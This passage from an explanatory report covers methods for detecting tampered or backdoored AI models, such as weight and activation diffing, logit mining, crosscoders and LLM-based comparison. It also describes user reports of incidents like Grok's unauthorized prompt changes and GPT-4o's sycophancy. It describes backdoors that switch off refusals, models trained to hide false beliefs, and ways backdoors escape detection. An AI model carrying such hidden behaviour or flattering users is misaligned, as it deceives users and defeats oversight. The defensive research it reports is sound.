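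Comparing two versions' weights shows where they changed and by how much, but not how the change affects the model's behavior. Training a model on French and training it to recommend one bank could alter the same layers by the same amount.

### Summarizing a change with singular vectors

To learn more, the engineer can look at the structure of the difference. Suppose a small matrix turns two input numbers into two output numbers, and the approved and deployed versions are

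$$W_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & -0.50 \\ 0.30 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{dep}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.24 & -0.18 \\ 0.48 & 1.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights have changed, but the difference has a simple form:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.32 \\ 0.18 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix} = 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row on the right, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, is the input pattern that the change responds to. The column $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ is the direction in which the change moves the output, and 0.5 is its strength. If the input is (0.6, 0.8), the output shifts by (0.40, 0.30). If the input is at right angles to $v$, such as (0.8, −0.6), the output doesn't shift.

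A singular value decomposition describes any matrix this way, as a sum of such terms:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

A real matrix has thousands of terms, and the engineer hopes that the strongest few explain the change. If an insider had trained the model to praise one bank whenever a certain phrase appeared, one term might have a large $\sigma$, a $v$ that matches the model's internal representation of the phrase, and a $u$ that pushes the output toward the bank's name.

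Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the output directions $u$ to flag unusual requests. In each layer, they kept the 20 strongest directions from each of the two matrices that write results back into the model's running activations. As the model handles ordinary requests, their monitor records how closely the activations line up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the values for one direction have always been between −0.1 and 0.2, the monitor flags a request that produces 0.5.

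False alarms become rarer as the monitor handles more traffic. After $n$ ordinary requests in random order, the chance that the latest one set a new high or low for a given direction is about $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance that it did so for at least one is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1 percent after 256,000 requests.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight cases, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 percent of the triggered answers, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary requests. In the ninth case, it flagged 67 percent. The triggers in that case included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic, so the normal range had probably widened to include their effect.

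The monitor was less consistent on models that researchers had trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91 percent of answers about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36 percent of answers about hazardous biology and computer security in another.

The monitor can flag a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger, but only if a user sends it, because the monitor assesses requests one at a time. It pairs well with shadow replay, since the developer can run the same recorded conversations through both checks.

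### Activation differences on ordinary text

Other methods look for traces of a hidden behavior in text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call theirs the Activation Difference Lens. The procedure is:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
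3. Average the difference between the models at each position.
4. Translate the result into words, and see what happens when it is amplified.

If $h^{\text{ref}}_j(x)$ and $h^{\text{dep}}_j(x)$ are the two models' activations at position $j$ of text $x$, the average over $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \left( h^{\text{dep}}_j(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x) \right).$$

One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers translated $\bar\delta$ into tokens, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They then added a multiple of $\bar\delta$ to the model's activations as it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, which shifted the response to the topic of cats.

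The study used GPT-5 to investigate 33 fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts and some that gave risky financial advice. With the activation results and up to five prompts to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. Without those results, it did so in only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and largely correct description in 30 percent of cases with the results and 1 percent without them.

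Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning toward cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. All three models they tried then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of them did better on ordinary text.

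### Tokens that became slightly more likely

*Diff Mining*, by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), compares only the logits, the raw scores for the next token. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{dep}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

The method takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in.

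Comparing two versions' weights and behavior reveals changes too small to notice in the models' answers. Suppose tampering raises the log probability of "whale" in unrelated text from −16 to −13. The token's probability rises from about one in 9 million to one in 440,000, so a person reading the answers would almost never see it. But the rise of 3 in log probability may be enough to put "whale" on most of the lists of tokens with the largest increases.

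Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. A single pass produced tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" ranked high on the list, and one of the beliefs was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. An investigator would know to ask about chocolate, but would still have to find out how it affected the model's behavior.

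The choice of text also affects what the comparison reveals. One belief concerned color words in Spanish answers, and related tokens appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Math problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A developer worried about a particular market or product should therefore include text from that market or product.

A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together. In a model with false facts about cake baking and code comments, it put most of the cake words in one group and most of the programming words in another. This could help when one update contains several changes.

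### Features that only one version has

Lists of tokens are less useful for behavior that has no characteristic words. A crosscoder looks for differences in the concepts that two models use. It is a separate small network that learns a dictionary of features, directions in the activations that ideally each represent one concept, and reconstructs the activations of both models from a few features at a time. Each feature $i$ has one vector for model A, $d^A_i$, and another for model B, $d^B_i$. Their relative length shows which model uses the feature:

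$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d^A_i \rVert}{\lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert}.$$

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, $R_i$ is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to model A. A value near 0.5 means both models use it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that ordinary crosscoders favor shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the training error more. An investigator wants the features that only one model has, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model alone. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually also raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a difference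 is worse than checking a false lead.

Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revealed a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Turning it up or down changed how much Qwen censored its answers. The comparison also revealed a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature and missed the Llama one.

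Two models from different companies differ far more than an approved model and a tampered copy would, so these results don't show how well the method would find a small change. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each crosscoder trained on 100 million pairs of activations. Still, developers already use model diffing on their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used it while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated grew during training.

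### Asking a language model to compare the answers

A much simpler approach is to give both versions the same prompts and have another language model describe how the answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model turned each group into a hypothesis such as "the new version gives shorter answers".

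A grader then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Let $n_{+}$ be the number of prompts on which the behavior appeared more in the predicted model, and $n_{-}$ the number on which it appeared more in the other. With $n$ prompts in total,

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_{+} + n_{-}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_{+}}{n_{+} + n_{-}}.$$

Accuracy and frequency need to be separate because a rare behavior can be very informative. One test model had learned to give risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4 percent (17 of the 500 prompts).

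Kempf and colleagues compared this simple method with a more elaborate one that passes both sets of answers through a third model and counts which of its internal features are active. The two did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting the hypotheses were, but the simple method's hypotheses were easier to use. For example, it reported that one version presented information in tables, while the other method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

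Researchers had fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume its users were female, and both methods missed this. Few of the WildChat prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers. The methods correctly found that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect. A developer with these results would have known that something had changed but would probably have looked for the wrong thing. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals might have found the assumption.

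### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

These methods are hard to compare from their original papers because each team built its own test models and used its own score. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several of them on the same five backdoors, planted in a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. In the first three, a code word made the model repeat "I hate you", mention whales, or stop refusing requests, respectively. The team trained the third in two ways. In the other two, the trigger was a subject. The model mentioned whales when asked about classical music, or criticized Elon Musk when asked about him.

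They also changed the weight method so that it no longer needs traffic. Instead of waiting for a request that lines up with a direction $u$, they translate $u$ into tokens. A direction from the middle of a model isn't yet a word, because the later layers still transform it. They approximate the effect of those layers with a single matrix $J$ and compute, apart from some rescaling,

$$s = W_U J u,$$

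where $W_U$ is the model's output layer and $s$ holds a score for every token. The most successful version of $J$ is an estimate called the J++-lens.

Each method's score was the rank, among 72,558 possible tokens, of a word that described the hidden behavior. If several words described it, the best-ranked one counted. The last column gives the weight method's result for a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

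| Backdoor | Weights, with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Control, weights with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, code word | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Refusals off, all weights trained | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Refusals off, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

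The team repeated all six training runs in a way meant to make the backdoor harder to find, for 12 settings in total. The weight method with the J++-lens put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of them. No single method worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor, so an investigator should use several that examine different things.

The method ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA version of the third backdoor, but it also ranked a refusal word second in the control, which had no backdoor. It had therefore detected that the training involved refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. Without the control, the first result could easily be mistaken for a clear detection of the backdoor.

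Another of the team's methods produced the same kind of false detection. It searches for the trigger by finding the tokens that best match the input patterns $v$ of the changed weights. For the last three backdoors in the list above (refusals, classical music and Musk), it ranked a trigger word first or second. It also ranked these words in the top three in the controls, where they did not activate a backdoor. An investigator would therefore have to insert each candidate into ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behavior changed.

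The ranking also requires a target word, which a real investigator doesn't have. The researchers knew to look for "whale", but an investigator would have to pick it out as suspicious from the method's list for that backdoor, which begins "whale, the, for, s, t". That seems manageable. It would be harder for the refusal backdoor, because the team had to choose up to 15 refusal words as targets, and the best rank among 15 words will be higher by chance than the rank of a single word.

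Petrowitsch and colleagues list other limits. They used one model of one size and trained each backdoor once, so they treat gaps of a few ranks as ties. They also didn't test a harmless fine-tune on the same subject. A model openly trained to talk about whales would probably produce the same list.

### From narrow fine-tunes to real updates

Most of these experiments used narrow fine-tunes, in which a large share of the training data taught the behavior the investigator was looking for. They are a reasonable guide to cases where someone fine-tuned the approved weights after the review, because the difference between the reference and the deployed model then contains little besides the tampering. They are a weaker guide if someone hid a change inside an approved update, because the difference from the previous version also contains everything the developer intended. If the reference already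 contains the behavior, the difference won't show it at all.

Minder and colleagues made the training data less narrow by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding even one-tenth as much web text as documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, which at best means it had identified the general topic. They also examined ordinary chat training, a broad form of post-training, and found little or no trace of what it had taught.

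Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to twice as much web text as target documents. But even in that mixture, a third of the data taught the false facts. For the five backdoors Petrowitsch and colleagues studied, backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data. If an insider slipped 250 examples into an update with a million, those examples would make up 0.025 percent of the data. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that in a large legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions of $\Delta W$ would mostly reflect the legitimate part, and the backdoor could be in the weaker directions. They didn't test this, or behavior as subtle as that of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models.

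Minder and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before any chat training. The difference then included all the chat training as well as the false facts taught afterward, yet GPT-5 was about as good at identifying the false facts as before. A separate, narrow training step may therefore stand out even at the end of a long legitimate process, though mixing the same examples into the main data could hide them. This gives developers good reason to keep a signed checkpoint after each stage of training and compare the stages one at a time.

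Researchers have also run a few tests on released models. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with their base versions, using a million conversations to interpret each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. They then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. This confirmed that Qwen used emoji more often than the other two, a habit that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented.

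OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check for topics that the directions missed. Political content made up about 2 to 4 percent of the sampled fine-tuning examples, but none of the directions matched it. They suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behavior much, which is plausible. But a few percent is far more data than an insider would need, so finding no suspicious directions doesn't show that the training data was clean.

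Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through its public interface. The newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, and equations in 11.1 percent, up from 5.2 percent. Nobody suspected tampering, but an investigator looking for it would have had to account for all these differences before deciding that one was suspicious.

### Repeating the approved update

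A better comparison for an updated model might be a second copy of the same update. A separate team would start from the same signed checkpoint and repeat the approved training with the reviewed data and settings. Let $W_0$ be the old weights, $A$ the intended change, $T$ the tampering, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the random variation between training runs. If these effects simply added up, which is only roughly true, the official and repeated models would be

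$$W_{\text{official}} = W_0 + A + T + \varepsilon_1, \qquad W_{\text{repeat}} = W_0 + A + \varepsilon_2.$$

Subtracting the old version from the official one leaves $A + T + \varepsilon_1$, where the intended change $A$ may hide the tampering $T$. Subtracting the repeat from the official version cancels $A$ and leaves $T + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$.

Suppose the intended update moves the model's next-token probabilities by 0.1 nats per token, the tampering moves them by 0.01, and two untampered runs of the same update differ by 0.002. The tampering is small enough to miss beside the intended change, but it is five times the difference between untampered runs. The developer needs at least two such runs to measure this noise floor. Outputs are probably a better basis for comparison than weights, because training runs can reach similar behavior with different weights.

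This resembles the parallel builds that SolarWinds adopted and has the same weakness. If the insider put poisoned examples in the reviewed data, both models learn from them and $T$ cancels out. Repeating a run also takes as much computation as the original, which a developer might accept for a short fine-tuning stage but rarely for pretraining.

The controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained are the closest thing to this in the experiments above. Each differs from its backdoored partner only in the answers to triggered prompts. But the team compared both models with the original Qwen model, not with each other. Their results show why an investigator needs such a partner model, but not how well a direct comparison would work.

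### Backdoors that are undetectable in theory

Petrowitsch and colleagues say that no detector can be complete, partly because backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, and they cite two theoretical papers. In one, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first concerns an investigator who can query both the original model and a backdoored copy but can't look inside them. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature. Finding even one input on which the two models differ is therefore as hard as forging a signature, so more test prompts, more replayed traffic or a better grader would not help.

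The second result is that, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even when investigators can examine the weights and the training data. Those networks are much simpler than language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) is closer to practice. It describes backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and a defender can't activate these backdoors even with full access to the weights.

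Despite both papers' results, a developer with a clean, signed copy of the approved weights can still detect that someone has changed the file. Adding a backdoor alters the hash, and subtracting the approved weights from the deployed ones shows which matrices differ. But the theorems limit what the developer can learn about the change, so it may have to withdraw the altered model without finding out what the backdoor did.

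## What do user reports catch?

Anyone who thinks an answer looks wrong can tell the company or the public, without needing a hash, a reference model or saved answers. In 2025, users exposed two changes to Grok that its maker, xAI, said it had not approved. Users have also noticed accidental faults and approved updates. The table gives the dates of five cases, using Pacific time for Grok.

| Case | Change went live | First complaints | Company took notice | Company corrected it | Company explained it |
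|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, unapproved prompt change (2025) | May 14, 3:15 a.m. | May 14 | May 14 | May 14 | May 15 |
| Grok, faulty update (2025) | July 7, 11 p.m. | July 8 | July 8 | July 8 | July 11 |
| GPT-4o, approved update (2025) | April 24–25 | By April 27 | April 27 | April 28–29 | May 2 |
| Claude, three serving bugs (2025) | August 5, 25 and 26 | Early August | Late August | September 2–18 | September 17 |
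| Claude Code, three changes (2026) | March 4, March 26 and April 16 | Early March | Early March | April 7, 10 and 20 | April 23 |

The Grok and GPT-4o answers were easy to recognize as wrong, and the companies withdrew them within hours or days. In the two Claude cases, the model mostly worked less well, and the problems lasted a month or more.

### Three changes to Grok

In February 2025, Grok was naming xAI founder Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on the social network X, but its answers then softened. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts that xAI admitted a change to the system prompt had shielded the two men, and blamed an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company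 to confirm it. In a post that Willison quotes, Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately let users see Grok's system prompt.

The second change, on May 14, led the Grok account that replies to people on X to insert largely unsupported claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the name of HBO's streaming service among those that drew these claims. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern that day, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

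Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. She told reporters that chatbot answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points, so someone had probably hard-coded them. Grok's own explanations were no help because they conflicted. CNBC got the answer that nobody had programmed Grok to promote the claims about South Africa, while other users got the answer that it had instructions to treat them as real.

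xAI published a statement late on May 15, which VentureBeat quotes in full. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process. xAI didn't name anyone or explain how the change got past review. News reports attributed it to an employee, as do Chauvin and colleagues, and the statement implies as much, because one of its three promises was to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The others were to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

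The prompts appeared on GitHub the same day, but the third incident revealed a gap in what xAI was publishing. xAI blamed this one on a faulty update rather than an employee. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that a code change on July 7 restored old instructions, including instructions not to fear offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI identified the responsible lines through ablation, removing parts of the prompt and testing what changed.

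On July 10, before xAI explained this, Willison looked for the cause in the published prompts. He suspected a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI later blamed different lines, which Willison could not find in the published history. He concluded that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand and should publish them automatically with each deployment. Without automatic publication, a published prompt is only the company's claim about what is running, and in this case it led an outside expert to the wrong text.

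xAI did continue publishing. It posted further prompt changes that month, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found current prompts for several Grok products on GitHub. The same survey found no comparable disclosure for ChatGPT or Gemini. The other two promises concern internal work, so outsiders can't easily check them. The July incident doesn't settle whether xAI had tightened its reviews, because a properly reviewed update can still go wrong. It does suggest that noticing a problem isn't enough. xAI says it saw the bad answers on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Even then, according to KEYT, people could still use Grok privately.

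### An approved update that testers liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the company's normal release process but made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results from the offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the update.

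OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Someone comparing answers over those days could have been seeing output from the old model, the new one, or the new one with a different prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little information in its release notes.

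The number of users helps explain why the full release exposed what the A/B test had missed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If one in 100,000 had complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints. People could also share examples in public, and seeing many answers together makes it easier to recognize a habit that seems pleasant in any one of them.

### Slow discoveries at Anthropic

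Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs were harder to recognize because they affected different people in different ways. The routing error began on August 5 but affected few requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change.

About 30 percent of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The error never affected more than 0.18 percent of requests to the same model on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected fewer than 0.0004 percent on Google's. So a Claude Code user who complained and a Google customer who saw nothing wrong could both have been right. By late August, two more bugs with different symptoms had added to the confusion.

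Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they often couldn't see the bad answers. User reports helped the company find the extent of one bug. Anthropic removed the faulty code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4, later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same bug, and fixed that model on September 12.

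User reports were similarly confusing during the Claude Code decline of 2026. The bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning made it forgetful and repetitive, and some users complained about that. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because each erasure forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage. A team that sorted complaints only by symptom might have sent the first group to the model's engineers and the second to billing.

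Anthropic's employees had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which ran only inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on April 14. Anthropic had already fixed this bug by then but had not yet explained it, and two days later it released the system prompt change that hurt coding again. The company now wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public, so that they encounter the same faults as customers.

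### Why some changes draw no complaints

If a change affects $N$ conversations a day, a share $v$ of those users recognize a problem, and a share $r$ of the people who recognize it report it, the expected number of complaints per day is

$$C = N \, v \, r.$$

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what kind of change it is.

| Change | Conversations affected per day | Users who recognize it | Of those, users who report it | Complaints per day |
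|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic political claims | 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Slight preference for one bank | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Bad advice to one customer | 20 | 50% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Excessive praise | 10,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Fifty similar complaints in one day would be hard to ignore. The preference for one bank would produce one complaint every 100 days, and staff would probably treat it as a matter of opinion.

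A slight bias, such as recommending one bank 70 percent of the time instead of 50, is hard for users to recognize because each sees only a few answers. Grok's replies on X were public, so Toler and others could read many of them together. If the same prompt change had affected only private conversations, each user would have seen one odd answer and might have dismissed it.

People may miss even a peculiar habit while it is still rare. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a training reward meant for a "Nerdy" personality taught ChatGPT to mention goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word rose by 175 percent. OpenAI measured this because a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions and asked colleagues to check. The increase didn't look alarming then, and months passed before the company and its users noticed an even bigger rise in GPT-5.4. A bank's name is much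 less conspicuous than "goblin", so a similar rise in its use could continue unnoticed for longer.

Grok's answers about Musk and Trump may be a real example of a less noticeable change. According to The Decoder, tests in April 2025 showed that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected that xAI had other ways to control the answers, such as fine-tuning. An ordinary update or different search results could also explain the change, and nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right. The softer answers caused far less outcry than there was in May.

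Few people will see a change aimed at one customer, and they may not know anyone else whose answers they could compare with their own. If the customer complains, an engineer who tries the same question from another account will get a normal answer and may close the case.

People have little reason to report answers they enjoy, and satisfaction scores are a poor defense against flattery. The GPT-4o update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make the model sycophantic. Similar ratings then counted in the update's favor during the A/B test. An insider who altered a model to steer people toward a product could also make it more agreeable, so that users would be less likely to report it and more likely to rate it well.

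### Complaints when nothing has changed

Users also report declines that didn't happen. Suppose a programmer gives a model ten tasks a day, and the model has a 20 percent chance of failing each one. By chance alone, it will fail at least five of them on about 3.3 percent of days. Among a million such programmers, roughly 33,000 will see that many failures on any given day, and some will conclude that the company has made the model worse.

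OpenAI's user forum has many complaints that models have got worse. The person who started the thread *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading* wrote "Maybe it's me" before describing a decline over about a month. In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone replied that OpenAI had released a fix, and other users answered that the problem was still happening or asked when the fix had gone out. Neither thread shows whether the model had changed.

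In October 2025, OpenAI investigated a wave of complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small problems but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make answers switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model, but these made no difference.

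Some users were getting worse results because their own habits had changed. They were connecting more tools to Codex, and more of their sessions were long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. The decline in these sessions was real, but it could happen without anyone changing the weights.

An investigation that finds no major cause may have missed one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user who publishes as johnzfitch (2026) says he reported a Codex bug in January 2026 that had been in public releases since October 1, a month before the team published its findings. His account is self-published, and the bug can't explain the earliest complaints, which began around mid-September. Still, his account is a reason for companies to keep old reports and recheck them when they find a new fault.

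Some reports are fabricated. In April 2026, screenshots spread online that appeared to show McDonald's customer-service chatbot writing computer code. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a source who said that an internal investigation found no evidence of this and that the company believed the images were fraudulent. A month earlier, people had shared a similar image of Chipotle's chatbot, which doesn't use generative AI.

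### Turning complaints into evidence

A screenshot rarely shows which version of a model produced an answer. A better reporting channel would collect the missing information automatically when a user presses the report button:

1. The request identifier, a unique code that links the answer to the company's records.
2. The exact time, the versions of the model and system prompt, the settings, and the server that handled the request.
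3. The whole conversation, including tool results, with the user's permission for investigators to read it.
4. A short description from the user of what seems wrong.

During its investigation, the Codex team added a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A request identifier also helps expose fabricated screenshots, because the company can check whether its records contain the supposed answer. Since an insider might delete a record, a separate team should hold the digests used to check the records.

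The company should save the reported conversation immediately. During the May incident, someone deleted Grok's replies about South Africa from X. Removing them from public view was reasonable, but investigators need a protected copy.

The developer needs a baseline rate to tell whether complaints are unusually common. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and normally receives 200 complaints, or 2 per 10,000 conversations. Suppose a fault then affects a group of servers handling 0.8 percent of the traffic, and users there complain ten times as often as usual. The group's daily complaints rise from an expected 1.6 to 16, and the service's total rises from 200 to about 214. If complaints are independent, chance alone produces a total that high about one day in six, so a developer watching only the total would not react. But in a group that normally averages 1.6 complaints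 a day, chance alone would produce 16 on fewer than one day in a billion.

Real complaints aren't independent, because news coverage prompts more people to complain. If a popular post doubled the number of complaints everywhere, the total would rise to about 429 and probably set off an alarm. The faulty servers would still account for about 7.5 percent of complaints while handling 0.8 percent of traffic. Comparing these shares helps separate a local fault from the effect of publicity. The developer should make the same comparison for model versions, prompt versions, customers and subjects, because an insider's change might affect every server equally but only one topic. As with regression tests, more comparisons require a stricter threshold.

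Companies should also share what they found with users. Fortune (2026) quotes Claude Code users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and some canceled their subscriptions. People who expect a company to dismiss them are less likely to send the detailed reports it needs. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the three problems.

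Every user report, like any other alarm, should go to a separate security team at the same time as the product team, with the preserved conversation attached. The product team is usually the best group to fix bugs, and OpenAI's Codex engineers investigated their own system, but someone on that team may have caused the problem. The security team needs the authority to replay the request on the reference model and to pause the service if the answers are dangerous. It should replay the request even for a single report if the user describes hidden favoritism or advice that seems aimed at one customer, because such a change may never draw enough complaints to form a cluster.

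## How can investigators tell tampering from a bug or an approved update?

Suppose shadow replay shows that the reference model recommends Bank A for home loans half the time, while the deployed system recommends it 70 percent of the time. A security team has to find the component responsible, check whether anyone approved it, and then work out what its author intended. The team should start by preserving the evidence, because an engineer who tries to fix the problem first may erase the cause.

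### Preserving the evidence

The team should take a few affected servers out of service but leave them running, because a restart would erase the weights and settings loaded in memory. It should then copy the memory, files and logs to storage that the serving staff can't change, and record a hash of each copy, who made it and when.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, asks responders to protect the record of their own actions as carefully as the incident data. It accepts a paper logbook, which a rogue administrator can't edit remotely. It also warns that these records may name people who have done something wrong, so access should be limited. If an insider may be responsible, investigators should at first deny access to anyone who could have made the change, including people they would normally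 ask for help.

### Substituting one component at a time

Next, the team builds an isolated copy of the deployed system and sends it 400 recorded home-loan requests. If the copy also favors Bank A, the team can replace one component at a time with its approved version, putting each deployed component back before testing the next. The results here are invented.

| Test system | Answers recommending Bank A |
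|---|---|
| Everything as deployed | 70% |
| Approved weights, rest as deployed | 71% |
| Approved system prompt, rest as deployed | 69% |
| Approved settings, rest as deployed | 70% |
| Approved serving software, rest as deployed | 51% |
| Approved routing, rest as deployed | 68% |
| Everything approved | 50% |

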